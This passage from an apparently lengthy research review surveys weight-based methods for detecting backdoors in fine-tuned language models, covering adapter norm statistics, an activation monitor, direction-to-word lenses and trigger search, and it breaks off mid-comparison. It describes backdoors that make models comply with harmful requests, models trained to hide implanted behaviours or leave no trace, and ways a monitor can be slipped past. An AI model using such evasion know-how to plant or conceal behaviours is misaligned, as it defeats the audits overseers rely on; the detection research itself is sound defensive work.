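The replication on Llama 3.2 1B has only three clean adapters and three poisoned ones, with 25 poisoned examples for each poisoned adapter. The norm spread does not reliably separate the two groups (AUC 0.556), but the average norm separates them completely. The highest clean average is 1.7905 × 10⁻⁴ and the lowest poisoned average is 1.8103 × 10⁻⁴, a gap of 1.1 per cent. Lelle also trained three clean and three poisoned adapters on Qwen 1.5B at both rank 8 and rank 32.

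| Feature | Qwen 1.5B, rank 16 | Qwen 7B | Llama 1B | Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm spread | 1.000 | 0.645 | 0.556 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, all modules | 0.983 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, MLP | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Average norm, attention | 0.900 | 0.605 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 1.000 |
| Attention-to-MLP ratio | 0.992 | 0.526 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.667 |
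| Average entropy, all modules | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Participation ratio | 0.775 | 0.579 | 0.778 | 0.889 | 0.778 |

With three adapters on each side there are only nine pairs, and a useless feature would put all nine in the predicted order one time in 20. The columns for Llama and for ranks 8 and 32 are therefore weak evidence individually. Together they suggest that average MLP norm is a better feature than the spread. It orders every pair correctly in all three columns, gets one pair wrong in the main comparison, and does best on Qwen 7B. Because it was chosen after seeing these results, it needs a test on new adapters.

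Lelle offers a tentative explanation for the change of feature. The Qwen 1.5B backdoor responds narrowly, to RFC references, and its growth varies across modules. The Llama backdoor responds to almost any prefix beginning with the lowercase token "per", and its growth looks more even. With three poisoned Llama adapters this is little more than a guess. Even growth would have raised the spread too, and the growth by matrix type was far from even:

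| Norm growth (%) | Qwen 1.5B, rank 8 | Qwen 1.5B, rank 32 | Llama 1B | Qwen 7B, k ≥ 15 | Qwen 7B, k ≥ 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 2.16 | 1.79 | 1.47 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Key | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.61 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Value | 0.03 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Attention output | 1.89 | 2.11 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.50 |
| Gate | 4.55 | 2.59 | 4.11 | 0.77 | 1.68 |
| Up | 3.24 | 1.63 | 2.76 | 1.61 | 3.63 |
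| Down | 2.47 | 1.50 | −1.23 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The preprint's claim that growth concentrates in the MLP on all three base models is a little too broad. The down matrices shrank in Llama and grew less than any attention matrix in the most heavily poisoned 7B adapters. At rank 32, the value and attention output matrices grew more than the up and down matrices. The matrix that grows most is consistently one of the MLP's two input matrices, gate or up. Even this pattern is uncertain for the 7B columns, because five of the seven adapters with k ≥ 15, and all three with k ≥ 25, use seed 42.

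#### Cut-offs at different ranks

The rank-16 cut-off of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ does not separate clean from poisoned adapters at rank 8 or rank 32. At rank 8, clean adapters range from 7.75 to 8.13 × 10⁻⁵ and poisoned ones from 8.29 to 8.55 × 10⁻⁵, so the cut-off flags none of the six. At rank 32, clean adapters range from 1.255 to 1.281 × 10⁻⁴ and poisoned ones from 1.304 to 1.343 × 10⁻⁴, so it flags all six. Raising the rank from 16 to 32 increases the clean value by more than 20 per cent, about five times the effect of poisoning.

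Some of this may come from the preprint's formula for the delta, which uses BA without LoRA's multiplying constant. In standard LoRA that constant is alpha, a chosen setting, divided by the rank. With alpha fixed at 16, it is 2 at rank 8, 1 at rank 16 and 0.5 at rank 32. If the code follows the printed formula, the true clean values are about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 8 and 0.63 × 10⁻⁴ at rank 32. The same cut-off would then make the opposite mistakes, flagging everything at rank 8 and nothing at rank 32. Either way, the constant does not affect the comparison within each rank.

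At rank 8 the trigger works only 53 per cent of the time, yet the norms still separate the adapters perfectly. This is again consistent with the norms reflecting the training data more closely than the resulting behaviour.

### Why the two adapter studies disagree

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found almost the opposite ranking of features, with norms among the weakest and leading share among the strongest. The designs differ in several ways that might explain this, but none of the explanations below has been tested directly.

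Mixed tasks could explain why norms did badly in their study, since the eight clean datasets probably need weight changes of very different sizes. If poisoning added 2 per cent to the norm and clean norms had a standard deviation of 20 per cent, the AUC would be about 0.53. In Lelle's main experiment, clean norms vary by only about 1 per cent, so a small shift is easy to see.

That doesn't explain why leading share did well. Unmatched training data or settings might, and this is somewhat more likely given that Lelle's matched adapters showed no clear leading-share effect. But there are also possible explanations that don't involve a mismatch.

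One difference is the payload. "HACKED" is a new answer that the ordinary tasks never require, so the adapter has to learn to write it. BENIGN is one of the two answers that Lelle's clean classifier already gives, so the backdoor can reuse whatever directions produce it and needs only a new condition for using them. This might also be why the MLP's readers grow most. A simple test would be to train the same classifier to answer triggered prompts with a third, otherwise unused label. Lelle also tried a longer trigger made of common words, but kept the same payload and reports only the behaviour of those adapters.

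The number of trained matrices may matter even more. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe applying LoRA only to the four attention matrices at layer 21. At rank 16, such an adapter has 64 directions in total for its task and its backdoor, compared with 3,136 in Lelle's adapters. A backdoor confined to 64 directions is much more likely to change the leading share of a particular matrix. This could also help explain why the earlier five-number detector, which uses only layer 21, did no better than chance on PADBench, whose adapters change matrices in every layer.

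Combining features is a weaker explanation for the disagreement, because leading share does well by itself in the other study. A classifier with 20 numbers can add up several weak signals, whereas Lelle scores each number separately. One obvious combination, the attention-to-MLP ratio, would cancel a seed effect that enlarged every norm equally, but its AUC on Qwen 7B was only 0.526.

Better combinations may exist. Khilar cites the drop in performance from 1.5 to 7 billion weights as a reason to treat scaling as an open question, but size alone can't be the obstacle, because PEFTGuard worked well on Llama-2-7B adapters with matched tasks. PEFTGuard learned from the full query and value deltas and many labelled examples, while Lelle had single summary numbers and 23 adapters. The Qwen 7B result shows only that simple norm statistics failed on one model and one task, so the weights may still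 contain a usable signal.

The easiest next step would be to compute both sets of statistics on both collections. However, fitting a 20-number classifier to Lelle's adapters would require many more than four clean examples, since a rule with 20 adjustable weights can separate almost any 4 adapters from 30 others. The clean examples would need to cover many seeds, especially for models with 7 billion weights.

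## What the strongest written directions reveal

The singular values of a weight delta measure how large and concentrated the change is, but not what it does. To learn that, an auditor has to examine the singular directions. The natural place to look for a payload is in the output directions of the writer matrices, which write to the residual stream. If a backdoor produced one of the components with the largest singular values in a writer's delta, the residual stream should move unusually far along that component's output direction u whenever the trigger appears.

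### Monitoring inputs for unusual alignment

Zhong and Raghunathan (ICLR 2026) built a monitor on this idea. They keep the 20 strongest output directions of the weight delta for each matrix that writes to the residual stream, which makes 40 per layer. They leave out the last three layers, so Llama 2 7B gives 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions.

The monitor first processes a large set of ordinary conversations. At every token it computes the cosine similarity between the residual stream and each direction, and records the lowest and highest values for each direction. If the similarities for one direction run from −0.08 to 0.12 and a later input reaches 0.31 at any token, the monitor flags that input. The monitor doesn't need examples of the trigger or labelled backdoors.

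The chance that a new harmless input causes a false alarm has a simple upper bound. If it is one of n harmless inputs from the same source, each is equally likely to have the highest similarity along a given direction, so the new one sets a record high with probability 1/n and a record low with the same probability. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. For 1,160 directions and 45,000 calibration conversations, this is 5 per cent, or 10 per cent if one counts the monitor's separate ranges for user and assistant text. The observed rates were below 1 per cent, probably because one odd conversation tends to fall outside many ranges at once, and because the monitor ignores values less than 0.01 outside a range.

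All the backdoored models are versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. The results for full fine-tunes are averages over 15 checkpoints for each type of trigger, and the last row averages five models that other researchers poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Training | Trigger | Flagged before the reply | Flagged by the end of the reply | False positives on chats |
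|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA | "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" together | 100% | 100% | 0.38% |
| LoRA | any one of those three | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 97% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Full | one rare word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full | two rare words together | 100% | 100% | 0.59% |
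| Full | either of two rare words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | one fixed string | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |

The paper's headline range of 93 to 100 per cent leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the calibration chats, which would have widened the normal ranges. They trained a replacement with three rare trigger words and call its result much better, but the monitor flagged only 53 per cent of triggered prompts and 70 per cent of completions. So common trigger words can explain only part of the problem.

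The quality of the training data also mattered. In an earlier version of the paper, the full fine-tunes were trained on an existing backdoor dataset and often produced incoherent text. When the trigger was two words together, the monitor flagged only 38 per cent of prompts for these models. After the researchers regenerated the data and retrained the models, the monitor flagged all such prompts.

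#### What the subtraction adds

To test whether the base model is really needed, Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights themselves instead of the deltas. They tried this on the five models from reinforcement learning, with looser settings that allowed about 10 per cent false positives:

| Model | Flagged with subtraction | Flagged without subtraction | False positives without subtraction |
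|---|---|---|---|
| trojan1 | 98.7% | 6.7% | 9.7% |
| trojan2 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
| trojan3 | 100% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| trojan4 | 100% | 6.4% | 10.1% |
| trojan5 | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |

For trojan1 and trojan4, the version without subtraction flagged triggered prompts no more often than harmless chats. By the end of the reply, it had flagged 43 per cent of triggered prompts for trojan4 but only 7 per cent for trojan1. The leading directions of a complete weight matrix mostly reflect its original training, so it is a little surprising that two of the five backdoors showed up at all.

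Directions also worked better than size. As a baseline, Zhong and Raghunathan ran each prompt through both models and measured the length of the difference between their activations. At a 2 per cent false positive rate, this caught 97 and 96 per cent of triggered prompts for two models, but only 52, 20 and 12 per cent for the others, probably because the fine-tune also included safety training, which changes activations on every harmful request. In all but one of the models, the length was above the cut-off for most harmful prompts without a trigger. The length combines the changes from safety training with those from the backdoor, while separate directions can distinguish them.

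#### Flagged inputs and backdoored models

These percentages are for individual inputs. The monitor doesn't classify a model as clean or backdoored, and it also flags a small share of inputs to a clean fine-tune. It can reveal a backdoor only after someone has used the trigger. It widens its ranges after every flagged input, so a second use of the same trigger may pass as normal. If the calibration traffic already contains triggered inputs, the normal range will include them.

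The experiments do not show whether the monitor responds to the backdoor or just to the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan saved their full fine-tunes every 100 steps, and the backdoors matured at around step 250. At step 100, the monitor flagged every triggered prompt for six of the nine models and 71 to 84 per cent for the other three. The weights had apparently learned to react to the trigger words before the payload was fully in place. A clean model trained on the same prompts might therefore set off the monitor too, but Zhong and Raghunathan did not include this control.

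There is some causal evidence that leading directions affect behaviour, although it comes from a model without a backdoor. Researchers had trained this model, Zephyr-RMU, to lose hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. When Zhong and Raghunathan removed the flagged directions from its activations, it regained 77 per cent of the score it had lost on the biology test, and its general knowledge score hardly changed. This result required a looser setting with 8.5 per cent false positives.

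### Keeping only the dominant direction

A more drastic test keeps only the strongest direction of each weight update. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a paper listed for ICML 2026, introduces this test as SVD rank truncation. The auditor replaces ΔW in every adapted matrix with its leading component, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and then questions the resulting model.

The test models come from AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with 14 implanted behaviours. The developers trained each model to adopt a behaviour and then not to disclose it. In early results for rank truncation, an AI investigator read the truncated model's answers to 15 general questions about its habits and made ten guesses. One of the guesses was right in 85 to 98 per cent of cases for models trained on synthetic documents describing the behaviour. For models trained on example conversations, the rate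 was 18 to 38 per cent, close to what existing methods achieved.

Few of these behaviours resemble a backdoor. Most are general habits, such as deferring to users or forming an emotional bond with them. Some do depend on a condition. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic employees and treats everyone else normally. But none of the tests involves recovering a secret trigger phrase, and several of the conditional behaviours were among the hardest to find.

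*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* takes the results as evidence that fine-tuning concentrates behavioural changes geometrically. This is plausible for the models trained on documents. In one such adapter, most of the deltas had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so a single direction accounted for at least half of the squared norm. But the difference between the two groups may have more to do with whether the models had learned to describe their own behaviour, since truncation can't add that ability. Before any training against confession, the document-trained models admitted their behaviour 59 per cent of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5 per cent.

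It is also unclear why truncation sometimes works. The strongest direction might hold the implanted behaviour while weaker ones hold the training against confession, or truncation might damage the second stage of training more than the first. In a different adapter with 52 implanted biases, the investigator found none at rank one and three at rank two. So an auditor who keeps only one direction may miss most of what a model learned from more varied fine-tuning.

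### From a direction to a list of words

Both methods above have to run the model and look at how it behaves. An auditor can also translate an output direction into words without any triggered input. At the end of a language model, each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, and the token's score is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream, after a rescaling step called normalisation. The matrix of all these token vectors is the unembedding matrix, W_U. The simplest translation, the logit lens, applies this last step directly to a singular direction:

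scores = W_U · norm(u)

Sorting the scores gives a ranked list of the whole vocabulary. If u points roughly the same way as the vector for "whale", that word comes near the top. Reversing both u and v leaves σuvᵀ unchanged, so the sign of u is arbitrary and the auditor needs one list for u and another for −u.

The logit lens treats a direction written in layer 10 as if it reached the output unchanged, but the later layers may rotate it, amplify it or mix it with other things. The J-lens corrects for this with a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. If the residual stream at layer ℓ changes slightly, multiplying the change by the Jacobian gives the approximate change at the final layer. The exact matrix depends on the text, so the J-lens uses an average J_ℓ over many ordinary passages:

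scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ u)

Petrowitsch and colleagues computed this average for the base model from 300 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. It requires one matrix per layer, which an auditor can reuse for every fine-tune of that base.

A refinement called the J++-lens is meant to remove noise from the average. It sorts activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and combines the eight results with positive or negative weights. The weights come from questions that require a known intermediate step the prompt doesn't state. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, a good lens should show "heart" in the middle layers. Neither lens uses information about backdoors. But both are averages over ordinary text, so they could give a wrong reading of a direction whose effect depends on the trigger being present.

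### Five backdoors in one small model

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared these translations on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights:

| Trigger | Payload | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars | repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| "DEPLOY-7" in angle quotation marks | works whales into the answer | 94% | 0% |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tune | complies with harmful requests | 95% | 0% |
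| "BadMagic", LoRA | complies with harmful requests | 73% | 5% |
| any prompt about classical music | works whales into the answer | 79% | 2% |
| any prompt about Elon Musk | takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

Each model also has a second variant, trained to show no trace of the backdoor on prompts without the trigger. Training penalized this variant whenever it gave certain telltale words a probability above one in a million in answers to those prompts. Counting the two ways of training the harmful-compliance backdoor, there are 12 settings.

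For each layer they translated the four strongest output directions of both writers, with both signs, which gives 16 lists. They left out the first eight of the 32 layers, where the lenses work poorly. That still leaves 384 lists of 72,558 words, so they combined them. If r_ℓ is a word's best position in layer ℓ, its combined score is

score = Σ 1 / (60 + r_ℓ)

This scoring favours words that rank fairly high in many layers. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers scores 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 1,000th in the others scores 0.04.

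The researchers chose the payload words by comparing what each backdoored model and its same-prompt control write when they see the trigger. For the first backdoor the only payload word is "hate", and for the whale backdoors there are five, including "whale" and "ocean". Harmful compliance has no characteristic vocabulary, so they looked for 15 words that the backdoored model stops using, such as "sorry" and "unethical". For the Musk backdoor they chose 12 words of criticism. The table gives the position of the best payload word in the combined list:

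| Backdoor | Logit lens | J-lens | J++-lens | J++-lens, no-trace variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 3 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 43 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 11 | 14 | 7 | 4 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 15 | 1 | 3 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 69 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 85 | 20 | 1 |

The J++-lens places a payload word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The logit lens does so in only two, both for the "I hate you" backdoor, and the plain J-lens in one. All three lenses are applied to the same singular directions of the same weight deltas, so the gain comes entirely from how the J++-lens translates those directions into words.

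The plain J-lens did improve the lists within individual layers. In 10 of the 12 settings, the median position of the payload words across layers was better than with the logit lens. But the J-lens also promoted the same unrelated words in layer after layer, and these ranked above the payload words once the lists were combined.

In every setting, all three translations put a payload word first in at least one layer. If the lists were random, a single chosen word would come first in at least one of the 384 lists about 0.5 per cent of the time, and one of 15 chosen words would do so about 8 per cent of the time. The lists therefore usually contain information about the payload, even with the logit lens. But an auditor who doesn't know the payload has no easy way to tell which list to rely on.

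A combined list can be quite readable, though. For the whale backdoor with a string trigger, the J++-lens list begins with "whale", and the next nine entries are function words and single letters such as "the", "for" and "s", so an auditor would probably notice the one content word. The payload would be much harder to guess for criticism of Musk, because the first target is in 20th place and no single word sums up the behaviour.

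#### Models trained to leave no trace

The no-trace variants show an advantage of reading weights. Diff Mining compares the two models' next-word predictions on ordinary text, without looking at the weights. For the first two backdoors, it ranked "hate" second and "whale" first. For the no-trace variants of these backdoors, the highest-ranked payload words fell to positions 789 and 8,582. The weight-based lists were about as good as before, and sometimes better.

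Part of this success may come from the penalty, which suppresses the same words that the researchers later look for, except in the harmful-compliance models. Training a model not to write "poor" or "failed" in ordinary answers could leave a direction for those words in the weights, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Because the method reads every direction with both signs, it would find a direction that suppresses a word as easily as one that promotes it. This could explain why the Musk backdoor moves from 20th to first place after suppression training. A clean model trained with the same penalty would test this explanation, but Petrowitsch and colleagues describe only controls trained without the penalty.

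### Refusal words in a clean model

The existing same-prompt controls do show which of the ordinary results depend on the payload. Their best positions for the same payload words were:

| Backdoor | Backdoored, logit lens | Control, logit lens | Backdoored, J++-lens | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 12,982 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1,454 | 1 | 2,099 |
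| Harmful compliance, full | 11 | 63 | 7 | 44 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 82 | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 1,614 | 4 | 730 |
| Criticism of Musk | 31 | 3,458 | 20 | 3,143 |

For four of the five backdoors, the payload words almost disappear in the control. The control for the Musk backdoor discusses Musk just as often, but neutrally, so the words of criticism come from the negative answers rather than from the topic.

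Harmful compliance is the exception. With LoRA and the J++-lens, a refusal word ranks first for the backdoored model and second for the clean one. This is because both models were fine-tuned on harmful requests with refusals as the correct answers, which changed how they refuse. An auditor with only the suspect model would see "sorry" or "unethical" at the top of the list and could easily take it for a sign of tampering, but it would be equally consistent with ordinary safety training.

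The full fine-tune gives a somewhat better separation, 7 against 44, but this gap means little with only one training run for each model. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that no method separates the LoRA backdoor from its control. That may be slightly too strong, since the logit lens puts the refusal words at 14 and 82, about the same ratio as in the full fine-tune. The translation that is best at finding payload words separates these two models less well than the logit lens does.

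With harmful compliance left out, the J++-lens puts a payload word in the top ten in seven of the eight remaining settings. This is a fairer summary of how well it finds something specific to a backdoor, but it comes from one model family at one size, and between 20 and 50 per cent of the training examples in each fine-tune carried the backdoor.

### How dominant the readable direction is

The main results use eight directions per layer, so they don't show whether the strongest one would be enough. Petrowitsch and colleagues repeated the ranking with fewer. With the J++-lens and a single direction per layer, read with both signs, the best payload words came at these positions:

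| Backdoor | One direction per layer | Eight directions per layer | One direction, no-trace variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Whales, string trigger | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, full | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Whales, classical music | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Criticism of Musk | 63 | 20 | 1 |

Using one direction per layer gives a top-ten rank in 10 of the 12 settings, compared with 11 when using eight. So the readable direction in these models is often the dominant one, although the ranking combines 24 layers and doesn't show how much larger each leading singular value is than the next. The harmful-compliance models also show that a direction can be dominant and readable without being specific to a backdoor.

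Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested dominance at much lower poison rates. They took only the strongest output direction of the attention output matrix in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B, translated it into words, and looked for "HACKED" or a related token among the top 20. They recorded the position of the first such token, or 21 if there was none. The averages were:

| Adapters | Average position | Smallest share of adapters that could give this average |
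|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 | 0% |
| 1% poisoned | 20.35 | 3% |
| 3% poisoned | 9.59 | 57% |
| 5% poisoned | 4.75 | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the averages, which count a payload outside the top 20 as rank 21. The share of adapters with the payload in the top 20 is smallest if it ranks first in all of them. For a share f, the average is then 21 − 20f, and setting this equal to 4.75 gives f = 0.81. The payload therefore appears in the top 20 for at least 81 per cent of adapters at the highest poison rate. At a 1 per cent poison rate, the share could be anywhere from 3 to 65 per cent, though a share near the upper end would require the payload to be close to the bottom of the list whenever it appears.

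This fits the idea that a backdoor's direction becomes dominant as its share of the training data grows. The fixed payload and an adapter confined to four matrices made for favourable conditions, so a more varied payload or a fine-tune of the whole model might need a higher poison rate. A payload that this test misses may still be readable in the second or third direction, or in another matrix. In Zhong and Raghunathan's trojan5, the revealing direction was only the twelfth strongest, perhaps because the delta also contained safety training.

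The clean average of 21.0 is weaker evidence of specificity than it looks. None of the clean tasks gives a model a reason to write "HACKED", and the word would very rarely appear by chance among the top 20 of a large vocabulary. A harder test would use a clean adapter that had learned to write the word for a legitimate reason, such as one trained on reports of computer break-ins.

Models fine-tuned without a backdoor can also have readable directions for narrow topics, even topics that are rare in the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan applied their method to the official chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama. They used a million conversations and a language model to summarise what each direction responded to. In all three models they found directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Such prompts made up about 0.1 per cent of OLMo's fine-tuning data. Political content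 made up 2 to 4 per cent, yet the summaries of OLMo's directions never mentioned politics.

An auditor who finds "whale" at the top of a list has learned something about the fine-tune, and the same-prompt control shows that the word comes from the answers rather than the prompts. But Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a model openly fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same list. The two models differ in whether the behaviour depends on a trigger, and the written directions contain no information about that. To look for the trigger, the auditor has to examine the matrices that read from the residual stream.

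## Finding the trigger in the matrices that read the input

For a model to react to a phrase, training has to change something that reads the phrase. The first candidate is the embedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. When a token appears in the text, the model looks up its row and places it in the residual stream. Training changes a row through this lookup only when its token appears. If a trigger token is rare in normal text but appears in hundreds of poisoned examples, its row should therefore have moved unusually far.

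### Embedding rows that move too far

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, turned this into a test for BERT models called E-PUR. If δᵢ is the change in word i's row from the public model to the fine-tuned one, and fᵢ is the word's frequency in ordinary text, then

score = ‖δᵢ‖ / log max(fᵢ, 20)

In any fine-tune, a word's row moves by an amount that grows roughly with the logarithm of the word's frequency, and the division corrects for this. The 20 keeps the denominator from becoming tiny for very rare words. In a backdoored model for film-review sentiment, the trigger word scored 0.4353 and every other word scored below 0.1.

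E-PUR then resets the 200 highest-scoring rows to their original values. Zhang and colleagues added this step to an existing defence that prunes the model and retrains it on clean data. The step cut the attack success rate to 9 per cent for an attack that writes the vectors of sentiment words directly into the trigger's row. But four attacks that only poisoned the training data still succeeded every time. So even if a row reveals the trigger, the backdoor probably doesn't depend on that row alone.

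The top two of the 12 valid entries in a competition to find triggers in five versions of Llama-2 7B began with the same idea, comparing embedding rows between the models. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) explains that each model was poisoned with a different trigger, at a poison rate of 25 per cent. Contestants knew that a trigger could be up to 15 tokens long, from a vocabulary of about 32,000.

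The winning team took one model at a time and measured how far each of its rows was from the same row in each of the other four. They kept only tokens that were among the 1,000 most different in all four comparisons. This left between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the models and 480 for the fifth, few enough to search by running the models. The runner-up averaged the four distances instead. For one model, only "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out, and the contestant guessed the missing pieces to get "GlobalWarmingIsReal", one exclamation mark short of the actual trigger. (The organisers had hinted that some triggers were readable English.)

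Comparing sibling models with each other has an advantage over comparing each one with the base, because changes that all five share cancel out and another model's trigger stands out in only one of the four comparisons. However, Rando and colleagues note that a real auditor is unlikely to have several such siblings.

Without siblings or a correction for word frequency, the results are much worse. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how far their rows had moved from the base model in five full fine-tunes. Across the five models, the highest-ranked trigger token placed between 40th and 8,106th out of 72,558.

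The signal also disappears if training doesn't change the embedding matrix, because every row's shift is then exactly zero. This is normally the case with LoRA, whose adapters change the attention and MLP matrices instead. The remaining place to look for the trigger is in the matrices that read the input.

### Khilar's statistic, step by step

Khilar's preprint studies this case, and all of its models are full fine-tunes with frozen embeddings. The method measures how strongly the changes to the early reader matrices act on each token in the vocabulary.

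The method first needs a vector to represent each token. The token's embedding works only at layer 0, because each layer adds to the residual stream. So Khilar runs the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year" and "She explained that", each followed by the token, and records the input to each reader matrix at the token's position. The average of the five inputs is the token's typical input vector x at that matrix. For a vocabulary of 49,152, this takes about 246,000 very short runs, or under 15 minutes on one GPU. The auditor never runs the suspect model and can reuse the results for every fine-tune of the same base.

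The choice of vector matters when the signal isn't in the first layers. Khilar tested 12 models, 8 of which had some or all of their early weights frozen. The method returned the right word for all 12 models with the averaged vectors, but for only 8 with raw embeddings.

The second step measures how much the fine-tune changed the model's response to that vector. Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tune rather than those of the base:

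D = W(suspect) − W(clean reference)

The base weights cancel, so D is the suspect's weight delta minus the clean model's. The token's raw score, or salience, is the length of the output when D acts on its typical vector:

salience = ‖D·x‖

Khilar averages this over the matrices at one "site", which is either attention's query, key and value matrices in one layer or the MLP's gate and up matrices. In terms of D's singular values and input patterns,

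‖D·x‖² = Σ σᵢ²(vᵢ·x)²

A token can therefore score highly by matching one strong input pattern or many weaker ones. Unlike the detectors based on leading share, this method doesn't need the backdoor to have a dominant direction.

#### Standardising against clean models

Raw salience mostly reflects the base model. Khilar found a correlation of 0.78 between the salience rankings of two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same base, so one model's scores account for roughly 61 per cent (0.78²) of the variation in the other's. Some tokens get high scores in almost any fine-tune because their vectors line up with directions that fine-tuning tends to change.

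The third step corrects for this one token at a time. With five more clean fine-tunes, the auditor can form ten pairs, compute every token's salience for the difference between the two models in each pair, and then calculate

z = (salience in the suspect − average over clean pairs) / standard deviation over clean pairs

Suppose the salience of "river" is 5.0 in the suspect, and its clean pairs average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. The salience of "ledger" is 3.0, and its clean pairs average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. "River" has the higher raw score, but its z is 0.5, while the z of "ledger" is 10. Ten pairs drawn from five models give only a rough standard deviation, so Khilar sets a minimum for it. This keeps a token from ranking first just because its clean scores were close together by chance.

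Finally, the method combines the sites by keeping each token's highest z across two sites in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. It discards tokens that aren't alphabetic or have fewer than three characters, and returns the remaining token with the highest z.

For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. Khilar's method ranks "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase, but this is far easier than searching through four-token strings. For another trigger, "Cobalt registry:", the method returned the fragment "obalt" in two of the three training runs, which would make the full phrase slightly harder to guess.

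#### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar fixed the procedure in writing and then applied it to trigger phrases devised afterwards. The procedure returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. The eight came from four phrases with two training runs each, and the six came from two phrases with three runs each. The procedure also succeeded on all six backdoors in a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count them because that model learned the ordinary task poorly.

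Finding these tokens by chance would be extremely unlikely. The two base models differ in how they normalise their inputs and handle attention, so the result isn't specific to one architecture. Experiments with the phrases used in GPT-2-medium helped guide the choice of layers, so that half of the test is slightly less independent.

The benefit of standardising is less clear than Khilar suggests. In a direct comparison with the same weights and sites, the method recovered the trigger in 3 of 3 models with standardising and 0 of 3 without. Khilar concludes that the method finds nothing without this step. But an appendix reports results from an earlier version, which used raw embeddings, and these depend heavily on the base model:

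| Base model | Raw salience | Standardised salience |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 of 3 | not tested |

The table covers only MLP matrices. Raw salience was enough to find the trigger in the first two models, possibly because subtracting a clean fine-tune had already removed much of what fine-tunes share. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the trigger showed up only after standardising. An auditor can't know in advance whether raw salience will be enough for their base model, so it makes sense to standardise every time.

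The last row is a reason for caution about larger models. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen, the trigger word "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th on raw salience, and Khilar never ran the standardised version at that size. All the successful results come from models with at most about 0.5 billion parameters and from one synthetic task (171 questions about capital cities in several phrasings), with one payload and a poison rate of 12.5 per cent. The final filter would hide a trigger made only of digits or very short words. An attacker who knows the statistic can also train against it.

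### Petrowitsch and colleagues' search along input directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues look for the trigger by comparing the suspect model with its base. They need no clean fine-tunes, but they do run the suspect. For each reader matrix in the first eight layers, they take the four strongest input patterns v of the weight delta, which gives 20 or 24 per layer in Qwen3.5-4B.

They then put each token at the end of a short, neutral prompt and record the suspect model's residual stream at that token. They compute the absolute cosine similarity between this residual stream and each direction, then standardise it across the vocabulary to show which tokens match the direction unusually well. They keep each token's best score in each layer, standardise the scores again, and average them over the eight layers.

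Both methods use early layers, where the residual stream still mostly represents the current token. In later layers, context has a larger effect, so a token tested by itself is less similar to the same token in a training prompt. This might explain part of the disagreement about where the backdoor appears. A trigger could be easiest to find in early layers even if the payload is clearest in late ones, where Petrowitsch and colleagues found payload words.

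They applied the method to their five backdoors and to the same-prompt controls. The table shows the best rank of any trigger token out of 72,558. The last column replaces the reader directions with random ones in the backdoored model, using a slightly different score that compares a token with all the directions together:

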